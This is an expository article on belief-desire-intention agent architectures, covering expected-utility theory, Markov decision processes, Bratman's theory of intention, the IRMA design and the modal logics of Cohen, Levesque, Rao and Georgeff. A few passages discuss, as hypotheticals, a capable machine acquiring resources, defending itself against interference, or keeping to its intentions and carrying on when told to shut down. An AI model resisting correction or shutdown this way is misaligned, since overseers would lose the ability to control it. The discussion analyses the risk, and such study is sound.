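# Belief-desire-intention agents: an alternative to the expected-utility model of agency

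## The expected-utility model and the problem of limited time

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Its beliefs represent its surroundings, possibly wrongly. Its desires represent outcomes it favors, which may conflict. Its intentions are options it has settled on, which guide its later reasoning and action. Artificial intelligence researchers began developing the design in the late 1980s from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human intention. Engineers later used it in air-traffic management and in fault diagnosis for the space shuttle.

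The older and better-known model of a rational agent comes from decision theory. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, a probability-weighted measure of how good the results would be. BDI researchers objected on practical grounds that working out the best action takes time, and the world keeps changing while the agent is deciding.

### Choosing by expected utility

The word "agent" implies little in this field. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, and adds that the word doesn't imply acting on somebody's behalf. Poole and Mackworth's textbook (2023), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, counts worms, thermostats and countries as agents. It also judges an agent solely by how it acts, so two agents with the same effect on the world are equally good whatever goes on inside them.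 BDI is a proposal about what goes on inside an agent, so by that standard it is worth adopting only if it makes some difference to the agent's behaviour.

Expected-utility theory tells an agent how to choose when it does not know what its actions will lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an action A as

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

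Here o is a possible outcome, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent takes action A, and U(o) is the utility of o, a number for how good the agent considers it. The sign Σ means adding up the products for all possible outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a delivery robot has time to deliver only one of two parcels. The large parcel is worth 10 if it arrives, and the robot has a 0.6 chance of getting it there. The small parcel is worth 5 and has a 0.9 chance of arriving. A failed delivery is worth nothing. The robot compares 0.6 × 10 = 6 with 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and takes the large parcel, even though that delivery is more likely to fail.

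The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the small parcel were worth 7, it would still be less valuable than the large one, but its expected utility would be 6.3 and the robot should take it instead. Utilities are usually given numbers by means of gambles, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. On this approach, calling the small delivery half as good as the large one means that the agent would be indifferent between the small delivery for certain and an even chance of the large one or nothing.

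Von Neumann and Morgenstern also showed that if an agent's preferences over gambles meet a few conditions, one can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. One condition is that the agent can compare any two options. Another is transitivity, which rules out circular preferences. The classic argument for transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences would pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up with its original option and less money.

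The theorem does not require the agent to calculate expected utilities. "Expected-utility maximiser" can therefore mean either an agent whose choices fit that description from the outside or one that calculates expected utilities before each choice. The objection about limited time applies to the second meaning.

Artificial intelligence adopted this kind of rationality as its definition of success. According to Russell, some early researchers wanted to imitate human thinking, but the field settled on judging a machine's intelligence by how well its choice of actions should serve its objectives. He calls this the standard model: people supply the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Control engineers who minimise a cost function and economists who maximise a utility work in much the same way. Textbooks make some allowance for limits. Poole and Mackworth ask that an intelligent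 agent's actions suit its "perceptual and computational limitations" as well as its goals, but this leaves open how an agent with such limitations should choose.

### Choices in sequence

The parcel example involves a single choice, but most agents face a long series of choices, and each action changes the situation in which they make the next one. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a table of transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action), and a reward for each step. Earlier history does not affect the transition probabilities. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. An optimal policy does at least as well as any other policy from every state.

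Poole and Mackworth's chapter *Decision Processes* gives a small example. Each weekend, Sam is either healthy or sick, and he can party or relax. Partying always brings the larger immediate reward, 10 rather than 7 when he is healthy and 2 rather than 0 when he is sick. But a healthy Sam falls sick with probability 0.3 if he parties and 0.05 if he relaxes, and a sick Sam recovers with probability 0.1 if he parties and 0.5 if he relaxes. With two states and two actions, there are four possible policies.

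To compare the policies, one adds up Sam's expected rewards over all future weekends, giving each weekend 0.8 times the weight of the one before. The best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick. When Sam is healthy, partying this weekend is only slightly better than relaxing, with values of 35.71 and 35.10 if Sam chooses optimally afterwards. When Sam is sick, relaxing is worth 23.81 and partying 22.0, even though relaxing brings no reward that weekend.

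An agent with a policy hardly needs to think, because it can look up its present state and do what the policy prescribes. If an action misfires, the policy covers the resulting state too. But computing a policy beforehand often doesn't solve the problem of limited time. In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons (2006) explain that the computation has to establish the outcome of every possible action in every state, which is infeasible for many practical problems because they have too many states. They write that the BDI model arose largely because its founders thought decision-theoretic methods intractable. An agent without a complete policy has to do at least some of its thinking while it is acting.

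### Thinking while the world moves

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, encountered the problem in air-traffic management. Their 1995 paper *BDI Agents* describes OASIS, a system then on trial at Sydney airport. Such a system has to estimate when each aircraft will arrive, work out an efficient landing order, and send pilots instructions that will produce it. The wind may change while the program is calculating the order, and again while the aircraft are flying to meet their assigned times.

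A faster, rougher calculation reduces the first risk, because less can happen while it runs. Rao and Georgeff found two established, opposite answers to the second and rejected both. Decision theory calls for a new calculation whenever the situation changes, while ordinary software runs to the end without checking whether the job is still worth doing. If the system reconsiders at every step, it uses up time it needs for acting, and the action it finally picks may already be out of date. If it commits itself unconditionally, it may keep carrying out a plan that no longer serves its purpose.

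The delivery robot illustrates both halves of this dilemma. Suppose the person waiting for the large parcel is about to go out, so that every minute the robot spends computing lowers its chance of delivering that parcel by 0.05, while its chance of delivering the small parcel does not change. After four minutes, the chance for the large parcel has fallen to 0.4 and its expected utility to 4, below the small parcel's 4.5. The robot's choice of the large parcel was correct when the calculation began but is now wrong, and recalculating would take another four minutes. A robot that never recalculates avoids this delay, but it will keep carrying the large parcel to the house even after passing the recipient in the street.

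The arithmetic hides a further difficulty because it starts with two options already given. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, written in 1991, Rao and Georgeff (2013) object that decision theory presupposes an ideal agent that can consider every alternative before it decides. A real agent may be unable even to list them. It is resource-bounded, meaning that it has limited time and computation, and thinking uses up some of both.

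Rao and Georgeff's own answer lies between the extremes. The system stores its chosen course of action, follows it by default, and reconsiders only when something potentially significant happens. They explicitly assume that the system can tell at once which changes are potentially significant. If checking whether a change matters took as long as deciding afresh, commitment would save no time. The assumption looks reasonable for a landing sequence, since a program can instantly check whether the wind has shifted by more than a set amount. It looks much less safe for an agent that has to interpret, say, an ambiguous email.

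A decision theorist can reasonably reply that thinking is itself an action with benefits and drawbacks, so a sensible maximiser would recompute only when the expected improvement outweighed the drawbacks. On this view, Rao and Georgeff were attacking a maximiser that failed to account for the time it spent thinking.

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) set up almost exactly this comparison for language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model and store goals, observations and plans as text. They weigh the expected gain in future reward from replacing the old plan against the computation, the delay, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often. Their agent never works out this comparison explicitly, because doing so would itself take thought. Instead, training gives it a habit of replanning at roughly the right moments, and in between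 it follows its stored plan. That plan has the same function as Rao and Georgeff's stored course of action, so the decision theorist's repair seems to lead to much the same design that the BDI researchers wanted.

Paglieri and colleagues also varied how often an off-the-shelf language model made a new plan in two simulated worlds, a maze-like graph and a survival game. In each world, some intermediate frequency clearly beat both planning before every action and never planning at all. The worlds paused while the model was thinking, so lost time cannot explain why planning before every action did worse. The researchers attribute it to instability, with the agent doubling back or switching between subgoals. If this explanation is right, Rao and Georgeff's case for commitment was stronger than they knew, because too much reconsideration can hurt performance even when it takes no time away from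 acting.

An agent can lose most of its reward when the world does not wait for it to finish reasoning. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested language agents on versions of the arcade games Frogger and Snake that advanced after the model had written a fixed number of tokens (the word-fragments that a language model produces), whether or not it had chosen an action. An agent trained only in games that waited for it lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. Another agent, which was trained in games that did not wait and received new observations while it reasoned, lost 18% on familiar tasks when the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50. The model was small and the games were simple, so the exact figures will not carry over to other systems. The results still show that limited time remains a problem on computers much faster than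 those of the 1990s, and that training can remove much of it.

### The missing third component

Rao and Georgeff's stored course of action is the intention in "belief-desire-intention", and it is the only one of the three with no counterpart in decision theory. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021) gives the usual translation of the other two: subjective probabilities stand for beliefs, and utilities stand for desires. Both appear in the formula for expected utility, but no term there stands for what the agent has already decided. An earlier decision can affect the probabilities, because a robot already halfway to the large parcel's address has a better chance of delivering it, but having made the decision gives the agent no further reason to stick to it. A BDI agent, by contrast, keeps its intention by default and plans around it.

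The psychological terms can refer to simple computational states. In the panel discussion *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (Georgeff, Pell and colleagues), Georgeff allows that a belief may be just the value of a variable, and an intention just a running process that the system can interrupt.

Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, report that before the 1980s most philosophers thought intentions could be reduced to beliefs and desires. An intention to do something could be treated, for example, as a special kind of belief that one will do it. Bratman rejected this reduction, partly because he thought intentions have their own rules of rationality. An agent can rationally want to deliver both parcels when its battery will last for only one, but if it knows about the battery, it should not intend to deliver both. Many decision theorists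 were not persuaded, and in 1995 Rao and Georgeff still listed, among the main criticisms of their approach, the objection that an agent does not need all three of beliefs, desires and intentions.

An engineer can decide whether an agent should store intentions by asking whether it works better when it does. Safety is a separate question. Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself against interference, because both would help it achieve the objective. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. People would instead want the machine to have corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. Russell proposes leaving the machine uncertain about what people want,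 which changes its objective, but the machine would still be a maximiser.

Giving an agent intentions could make it safer or more dangerous. An agent that has settled on delivering a parcel does not constantly search all its possible actions for ways to raise its score, and that search is where it would be likely to come up with disabling an off-switch. But an agent that keeps to its intentions might also do so when somebody tries to correct it. And if its choices, taken together, still fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's description of a maximiser, storing its beliefs, desires and intentions separately may make no difference to the danger.

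## 1987–1988: Bratman's theory of intention and the architecture built on it

The idea of giving a program intentions came out of a philosophical dispute about people. When someone raises an arm to signal for a cab, it is natural to explain the intention by a desire to signal and a belief that raising an arm will do it. On this view, an intention is just the right connection between the movement, the desire and the belief. Bratman nicknames this a "glue theory" in his 1992 essay *Planning and the Stability of Intention*.

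Bratman started instead with intentions about the future, such as his own intention to fly home to San Francisco the following Sunday. He has not begun to act, so there is no movement yet to connect to a desire. But the intention already affects what else he can do that weekend, and his spouse's plans for meeting him depend on it. He gives two reasons for settling such things early. Deliberation takes time, which may be short when the moment to act arrives, and people need to coordinate what they do with one another and with their own later activities.

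Desires alone would not serve this purpose. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that people sometimes settle on one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. Suppose the delivery robot rates two routes to a house equally. Once it has settled on the northern route, it can plan to recharge at a station along the way. But its desires and its beliefs about the roads do not favour that route, so it has to record the choice separately from them.

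Bratman (1987) developed these ideas into a full theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that for Bratman even an agent's strongest desire is not yet an intention, because a desire need not commit the agent to anything. An intention controls what the agent does, persists by default, and gives the agent something to reason from.

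### What plans do for a reasoner

A plan gives the agent a problem to solve. Bratman has decided to fly on Sunday evening, so he needs a way to get from his hotel to the airport, and he can think about that instead of everything else he might do. This plan and his other plans together rule out some options. An afternoon limousine would get him to the airport, but he has arranged to meet an old friend then. A cab or a bus after the meeting would fit, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost.

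In 1988 Bratman and two artificial intelligence researchers at SRI International in California, David Israel and Martha Pollack, worked out what this would mean for a machine. Their paper, *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, adds that plans supply assumptions. Someone who intends to be at a meeting can normally assume, when planning other things, that she will be there.

Desires and beliefs still decide between the cab and the bus. The intention affects which options get as far as that comparison.

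For this to work, an agent's plans should be consistent, meaning that the agent could carry them all out together if its beliefs were true. Bratman's 1984 paper illustrates how strict this demand is with two video games. A player steers a missile towards a different target with each hand, knowing that the games shut down if both targets are about to be hit, so the player can hit at most one. Because each target is difficult and hitting either one earns a reward, it makes sense to try for both. But intending to hit both would be irrational, so Bratman concludes that the player does not intend to hit either target and only intends to try for each.

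Some philosophers find this contrived and prefer to say that consistency is a rule with exceptions. A program that may hold only consistent intentions cannot hedge between two incompatible goals unless its designer lets it store the attempts, rather than the successes, as its intentions.

Plans also need means-end coherence. As time passes, the agent has to fill in each plan with the steps it believes are by then necessary. Plans also need to be stable, meaning somewhat resistant to reconsideration, because an agent that constantly reconsidered its plans would save no thought by having them.

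Since an agent cannot foresee everything, detailed plans for the distant future are rarely worth making. Bratman and colleagues therefore expect plans to be partial. A plan can leave stretches of time open. For example, a woman plans to lecture until noon, buy a book on the way back, attend a meeting and collect her child from school, but has not decided what to do between the meeting and the school run. A plan can also specify an end without specifying the means. She has decided to buy the book, but not which route to take to the bookshop or which credit card to use.

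The missing details affect what the plan excludes. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch is compatible with a plan to buy the book, because she can pay by card, but not with a plan to buy the book with cash. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes that human memory can make an intention less specific without any deliberation. Someone who has settled on a particular job may gradually come to store the decision as a commitment to a kind of career. A comparable job elsewhere, which the original intention ruled out, then becomes admissible.

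### The 1988 architecture

Bratman and colleagues turned the theory into a block diagram for a program. The design later became known as IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture, though Cariani notes in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the name does not seem to occur in the 1988 paper.

The program has separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions, with the intentions organised into plans. A fourth store, the plan library, contains recipes that specify which actions produce which effects, and under what conditions. The agent knows how to carry out these recipes, but a recipe becomes a plan only when the agent adopts it.

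Two components propose new options. The means-end reasoner takes each unfinished plan and proposes ways to complete it. If the agent intends to read a certain book today, the reasoner might propose borrowing it from the library or buying it at the bookshop. It can run early, but it must run before the plan becomes incoherent for lack of means. The opportunity analyser responds to changes the agent perceives in its environment by proposing options that no existing plan calls for, including ways to avoid a threat.

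The compatibility filter then checks each option against the agent's plans. The agent deliberates over the compatible options, weighing competing ones against one another and adopting the winner as an intention. By default, it does not consider incompatible options further.

The filter override mechanism runs in parallel with the compatibility filter and contains conditions under which the agent should consider an incompatible option anyway. When an option meets one of these conditions, the agent suspends the conflicting part of its plan and deliberates between the old intention and the new option, and it may decide to keep the old intention.

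Bratman and colleagues illustrate the process with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie's first job is to fix a terminal with a faulty display. Rosie believes that picture tubes burn out regularly and assumes that this has happened here, so it sets off with a new tube, intending to fit it. When it arrives, it discovers that the contrast is turned off.

The opportunity analyser proposes turning up the contrast. The compatibility filter rejects this option because Rosie intends to fix the display by replacing the tube. But the option also triggers the override, perhaps because the designer told Rosie to reconsider whenever a much cheaper repair became available. Rosie then compares the two repairs and decides to turn up the contrast instead of replacing the tube, while keeping its intention to fix the display.

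Like Rao and Georgeff's check for significant changes, filtering has to take much less computation than deliberating. Bratman and colleagues suggest checking only for certain kinds of conflict, such as two actions that overlap in time, which fairly fast algorithms could already detect. They would also accept a filter that is "leaky", letting through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, or "clogged", blocking some that do not.

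They leave open how the agent deliberates. Cariani assumes that it uses some kind of expected-value calculation, and the architecture allows this. An IRMA agent could therefore maximise expected utility over the options that reach deliberation. In that case, any difference in safety between it and an ordinary maximiser would have to come from how it generates, filters and reopens options.

The design in the 1988 paper affects whether an agent would shut down when told to, though the paper is not about that question. Stopping is incompatible with almost any plan the agent might be carrying out, so the filter would discard that option unless the designer had written an override condition for it. Even then, the agent might deliberate and decide to carry on.

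### Too cautious or too bold

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option makes it reconsider, and bold when it ignores such an option. Either can be a mistake. They classify the cases by whether the agent reconsiders, whether reconsidering changes the plan (or would have changed it), and whether the change is worth the time. Rosie provides an example of each:

| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Would reconsidering change the plan? | Worth the time? | Result |
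|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better than replacement | Yes | Yes | No | Caution does not pay |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | No | No | Caution does not pay |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | No | No | No | Boldness pays |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two is easy | No | Yes | Yes | Boldness does not pay |
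| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would crowd out important work | No | Yes | No | Boldness pays |

Compatible options are not in the table, because they go to deliberation anyway.

The last row is the most surprising, because Rosie fits the worse tube even though it knows about the better one and would have chosen it if it had compared the two. Bratman and colleagues still count this as good design, although the choice of tube looks like a mistake on its own, because deliberating and switching would together have been worse than carrying on with the job.

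An agent is too cautious if it often reconsiders its plans without benefit, and too bold if it often misses changes that would have been worth making. No setting of the override avoids both mistakes completely. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever an alternative to replacement comes up, even though it will sometimes waste time on a tube that is about to fail anyway. It should probably ignore spares if the tubes are much alike, even though it will occasionally miss a better one.

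A perfect override would also make deliberation pointless. If the agent reconsidered only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, it could adopt the new option without deliberating.

Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. The second adjustment looks harder because the agent may not find out that an option it never evaluated was better, whereas it can easily record that it deliberated and changed nothing.

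The 1988 paper does not specify the override conditions. From 1990, researchers tested simple rules in simulated worlds, but according to Cariani, much of the later BDI work dropped the filter override.

### Whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires

Many philosophers did not accept that intentions are a separate kind of mental state. Cariani cites David Velleman and Michael Ridge for the view that intentions are combinations of beliefs and desires. Sinhababu (2013) gives a detailed version of this view in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*.

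On Sinhababu's account, an intention is a combination of desire and belief, not a third kind of state. An agent intends an outcome if it desires the outcome and believes it will be in a situation where a certain action would make the outcome more likely. The desire and belief must also be strong and well connected enough to start that action, without further reasoning, once the agent believes the situation has arrived. Their combined force is the strength of the desire multiplied by how much the action would raise the probability of satisfying it. The delivery robot intends to deliver the large parcel if it wants the parcel delivered, believes that turning left at the next junction would help, and will turn left as soon as it believes it has reached the junction. Sinhababu argues that desires can also account for the stability of intentions and their role in reasoning, partly because desires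 direct attention to whatever would satisfy them.

Cariani replies that this makes little difference to someone designing an agent. Even if human intentions are made of beliefs and desires, a program may work better if it handles intentions differently from other desires, and this is reason enough to store them separately. Sinhababu's claim is compatible with that, because he presents his account as a description of human psychology and accepts that people could follow Bratman and build artificial agents whose intentions are not made of beliefs and desires. The reduction does show, however, that a store labelled "intentions" achieves nothing unless the program treats its contents differently from other desires.

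Experiments suggest that people do treat their intentions differently. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues compared human participants with an optimal model, a Markov decision process in which the agent acts only to maximise expected future reward. Only the humans stuck to a plan despite setbacks, avoided paths that would tempt them to change it, and formed their next plan before finishing the current one. Their commitment to a plan also emerged gradually. The journal version, *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), interprets commitment as a way of regulating conflicting desires. The results count against modelling people as perfect maximisers, but they do not refute Sinhababu, because desires and beliefs need not produce optimal behaviour.

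A recent criticism is more awkward for the architecture because it concerns what intentions do. On Bratman's theory, forming an intention ends deliberation about that question and turns the agent's attention to means. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), another conference abstract, challenges this order with ideas from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the value of actions from their outcomes. Some of these agents also learn a model of how their actions change the world, and they decide what to do by simulating sequences of actions in it. This simulation is both planning and deliberation, so the agent can plan before it forms an intention. The agent also chooses means and ends together, because each simulated sequence already includes the means.

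The evidence comes from experiments in which people make one choice that affects which choices they get next. Their first choice changes when the experimenters alter the odds of reaching a later option or the reward for it, so people evidently look ahead before deciding. They could still store the result and leave some details for later, as the woman buying a book does with her credit card. The criticism makes it doubtful that people always settle ends before means, but there is still a practical reason to design programs that way, since simulating every detail in advance may take too long.

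*Beyond Deliberation* also defends filtering against a rival theory, Sripada's valuationism, which holds that people consult stored values at each decision and that intentions explain little. A filter based on value would admit a tempting option that conflicted with the agent's plans, whereas a consistency filter can drop it before the agent works out its value. IRMA's compatibility filter does the same, and it needs an override because some of the options it drops this way will be better than the plan.

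### Whether an intention can create a reason

Another objection is that if an intention counts as a reason to act on it, an agent can give itself a reason to do something just by choosing it. The delivery robot chose the large parcel, whose expected utility then fell to 4 while the small parcel's stayed at 4.5. Suppose the robot adds 1 point to any option it already intends. The large parcel now scores 5 and ranks first, although nothing about the delivery has improved.

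Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Bratman raised the problem in 1987. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, agrees with him that bootstrapping is not credible. An end may be pointless, stupid or harmful, and adopting it does not give anyone a reason to pursue it. But someone who intends an end and does not intend the means she believes necessary is irrational. It is puzzling why she is irrational if her intention gives her no reason to intend the means.

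Broome's solution is that rationality requires a person to satisfy a conditional: if she intends an end and believes that she must intend some means to achieve it, then she intends the means. In one of his examples, the Queen intends to catch a plane at ten and believes that she has to be awake at six to do so. She can satisfy the requirement either by intending to be awake at six or by giving up her intention to catch the plane. The requirement therefore doesn't imply that she has a reason to be awake at six, and if the trip is a bad idea, she may have none.

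Bratman himself answers that intentions provide what he calls framework reasons, which affect which options are relevant and admissible but do not count in favour of any of them. Intentions have this authority because planning helps agents satisfy their rational desires in the long run. In the robot's case, the intention to deliver the large parcel makes it less likely that the robot will compare the parcels again. If it does compare them, the small parcel has the higher value, 4.5 against 4 for the large one.

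The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a dilemma for this answer. If the benefits of having plans give the agent a reason to follow each particular plan, the bootstrapping problem returns. If they do not, the agent has good reason to maintain a habit that sometimes makes it act irrationally. Bratman later adopted Broome's conditional form of the requirement and argued that consistency and coherence also have value as part of governing oneself. The dispute continues. Brunero's *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection* lists philosophers who think intentions give reasons and others who think they do so only to break ties, and offers a new version of the objection against both groups. Piller's *The Bootstrapping Objection* (2013) argues that every version of Broome's objection fails.

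A designer can leave this question open by keeping intentions out of the scores and using them only to help determine when the agent compares its options.

### Bratman's conjecture about machines

In the 1992 essay, Bratman asks when a person should reconsider an intention. He imagines arriving at a theatre and finding that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he stopped to think, he might decide to go to a concert instead, but thinking takes time and effort. People rarely deliberate about whether to deliberate and rely on habits instead. Bratman thinks they would get hopelessly tangled up if they regularly deliberated about it.

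Bratman therefore judges reconsideration in two steps. A habit is reasonable if its expected long-run effect on satisfying the person's rational desires is good enough. Sticking to a plan without thinking is reasonable if it comes from a reasonable habit, even where reconsidering would have led to a better choice. A habit's effects include those on other people, who will be more willing, for example, to make lunch appointments with someone known to keep them.

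This resembles rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best consequences, and it is open to the same objection. J. J. C. Smart asked why someone who cares only about consequences should keep a promise to a dying person on a desert island when breaking it would do more good. He called following a rule in such cases "superstitious rule-worship". To avoid a similar charge, Bratman requires a person to reconsider her plan when it is obvious to her that she would do better to abandon it, even after allowing for the time and effort of reconsidering. He makes an exception if she has reason to distrust her own judgment.

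Edward McClennen wanted no such limit. He discussed a version of Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her sick for a few hours. A machine checks that she has the intention and is capable of acting on it, and she receives the money before she has to drink. By the afternoon she has nothing to gain from drinking, and if she can foresee that she will refuse, she fails the test. McClennen recommends being the kind of person who forms the intention and then drinks. Bratman thinks drinking would be unreasonable, because by then she would obviously do better not to.

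Bratman conjectures, however, that McClennen's approach may be the right one for artificial planners. Designers can compare general strategies for reconsideration, choose one that works well enough over the long run, and build it in. They can decide whether to include an exception for obvious cases by looking at its consequences. If a machine that drinks the toxin does better overall, they can build that machine. They do not face Smart's objection, because they use consequences only to choose the strategy and never have to disregard them in a particular case.

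Bratman contrasts such a machine with what he calls a reflective agent, which seeks a justification both for its rules and for each of its actions. His conjecture is therefore most plausible for a planner that simply runs its strategy. A machine that could ask why it should stick to its plan this time would be much closer to a reflective agent, and Smart's objection would arise in its own reasoning, whatever its designers had decided.

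## 1990–1993: Logics of belief, goal and intention

Bratman and colleagues did not specify the override conditions, so their design left open when an agent should give up an intention. In the early 1990s, two pairs of researchers tried to answer that question in formal logic. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined an intention as a kind of goal that the agent may drop only under stated conditions. Rao and Georgeff thought intention should be a basic attitude, like belief, and wrote three alternative rules for dropping an intention.

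### Possible worlds

Both logics are modal logics, which extend ordinary logic with operators that turn one sentence into another. If φ is the sentence "the recipient is at home", BEL(φ) is the sentence "the agent believes that the recipient is at home". Either sentence can be true without the other, so the logic needs a separate definition of when BEL(φ) is true.

The usual account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, past and future included. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds that fit its beliefs. Suppose the delivery robot believes that the recipient lives on Elm Street but has no belief either way about whether she is at home. She lives on Elm Street in every world that fits the robot's beliefs, but she is at home in only some of them.

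Logicians call these worlds belief-accessible, and the rule that picks them out in each situation an accessibility relation. Similarly, GOAL(φ) is true if φ is true in all the agent's goal-accessible worlds. An agent's goals are desires it has chosen to pursue, and unlike its other desires, they must be consistent with one another.

Both logics give belief the same four axioms, known together as KD45:

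- K: BEL(φ) ∧ BEL(φ → ψ) → BEL(ψ). The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs.
- D: BEL(φ) → ¬BEL(¬φ). It never believes both a sentence and its negation.
- 4: BEL(φ) → BEL(BEL(φ)). If it believes something, it believes that it does.
- 5: ¬BEL(φ) → BEL(¬BEL(φ)). If it does not believe something, it believes that it does not.

The symbols ∧, → and ¬ mean "and", "if … then" and "not". No axiom requires beliefs to be true, so the agent can be mistaken. Goals satisfy only the axioms K and D.

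### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals

In *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) looked for the principles that keep an agent's beliefs, goals, actions and intentions in balance. They opened with a story about a robot, Willie, that is first not committed enough to its tasks and then too committed.

Their main tool is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal if it believes that the goal is not yet achieved, wants it to come true at some point, and goes on wanting this until it believes one of three things: that the goal has been achieved, that it never will be, or that the reason for having it no longer holds. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, write a slightly revised version in symbols:

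PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL[ BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p) ]

Here x is the agent, p the goal and q the reason. The sign ∨ means "or", ◇p means p is true now or later, and □¬p means p is false from now on. UNTIL[A, B] means B stays true until A becomes true. For the delivery robot, p could be "the parcel has arrived" and q "the recipient still wants it". Leaving out q produces what Levesque and colleagues call fanatical commitment.

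A persistent goal need not involve the agent's own actions. The robot could have a persistent goal that the rain stop. To get from there to intention, Levesque and colleagues make the goal an action done knowingly:

INTEND(x, a, q) = PGOAL(x, DONE(x, [UNTIL(DONE(x, a), BEL(x, DOING(x, a)))]?; a), q)

The part in square brackets requires the agent to believe, until it has finished action a, that it is doing a. In the journal version, the agent only has to believe beforehand that it is about to do a.

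The belief clause excludes accidents. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) retells a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm in which a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. The man has not carried out his intention, because he killed his uncle by accident.

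On this account, an intention consists of beliefs and goals arranged over time. Cohen and Levesque therefore side with the philosophers who reduce intentions to other attitudes, although they wanted intentions, as they defined them, to play the roles Bratman had described.

### Goals that depend on a reason

The reason q is especially useful for an agent that works for somebody else. If the robot's goal depends on the recipient still wanting the parcel, the robot can stop when it gets a message that she has changed her mind. Reasons can also form a chain. The robot recharges in order to drive and drives in order to deliver, so driving can be the reason for recharging, and delivery the reason for driving. When the robot gives up the delivery, it no longer has a reason to drive or recharge.

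UNTIL only prevents the robot from dropping the goal too early. Once the robot has read the message, it may drop the goal or keep driving. In the other two cases, the logic requires it to give up the goal. An agent that believes the parcel will never arrive cannot consistently have its arrival as a goal, and an agent that believes the parcel has arrived no longer meets the first clause of the definition. The logic has no such requirement for when the reason disappears, so a designer who wants the robot to stop then has to add a rule.

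The clause also concerns only the robot's beliefs about what the recipient wants. A robot that never read the message, or believed it was forged, could keep its goal without breaking any rule.

The clause about impossibility also has a loophole. Cohen and Levesque treat each world as a single line of events with no alternative futures, so their closest equivalent to "impossible" is "never true from now on". If the robot believes that it is about to throw the parcel into a river, and therefore that the parcel will never arrive, it may drop the goal while still holding the parcel.

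Levesque and colleagues extended the definition to goals that two agents share. In their example, driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. If each driver has only his own intention, A may realise he is lost and speed away, leaving B puzzled, or B may recognise a street and pull over without telling A. Even considerate drivers can misread each other, because B may take an unexpected turn by A as a sign that A has given up.

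In their solution, a shared goal binds both drivers until they mutually believe that they have achieved it, that they never will, or that the reason for it no longer holds. Mutual belief means that each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on. A driver who privately discovers that the goal is unachievable gives it up, but must then let the other know. If a person and a software assistant shared a goal in this sense, the assistant could not abandon the task without telling the person. Levesque and colleagues assume that the agents can always reach mutual belief, which is doubtful when a connection may fail.

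### Rao and Georgeff's branching worlds

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff added a third operator, INTEND, with its own accessibility relation. An agent intends φ if φ is true in all of the agent's intention-accessible worlds.

Their worlds also differ in structure, since each is a tree with a single past and many possible futures. If the robot can turn left or right at a junction, the tree forks there. If the robot doesn't know whether the recipient is at home, there is one tree in which she is at home and another in which she is out. Branches within a tree therefore represent the agent's choices, and separate trees represent its uncertainty. Decision theorists draw the same distinction between choice and chance in their decision trees, and Rao and Georgeff showed how to convert those trees into possible worlds.

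Two operators, optional and inevitable, describe the branches. A statement about the future is optional if it is true on at least one path from the present moment, and inevitable if it is true on every path. In Rao and Georgeff's examples, it is optional that John will eventually visit London and inevitable that the world will eventually end.

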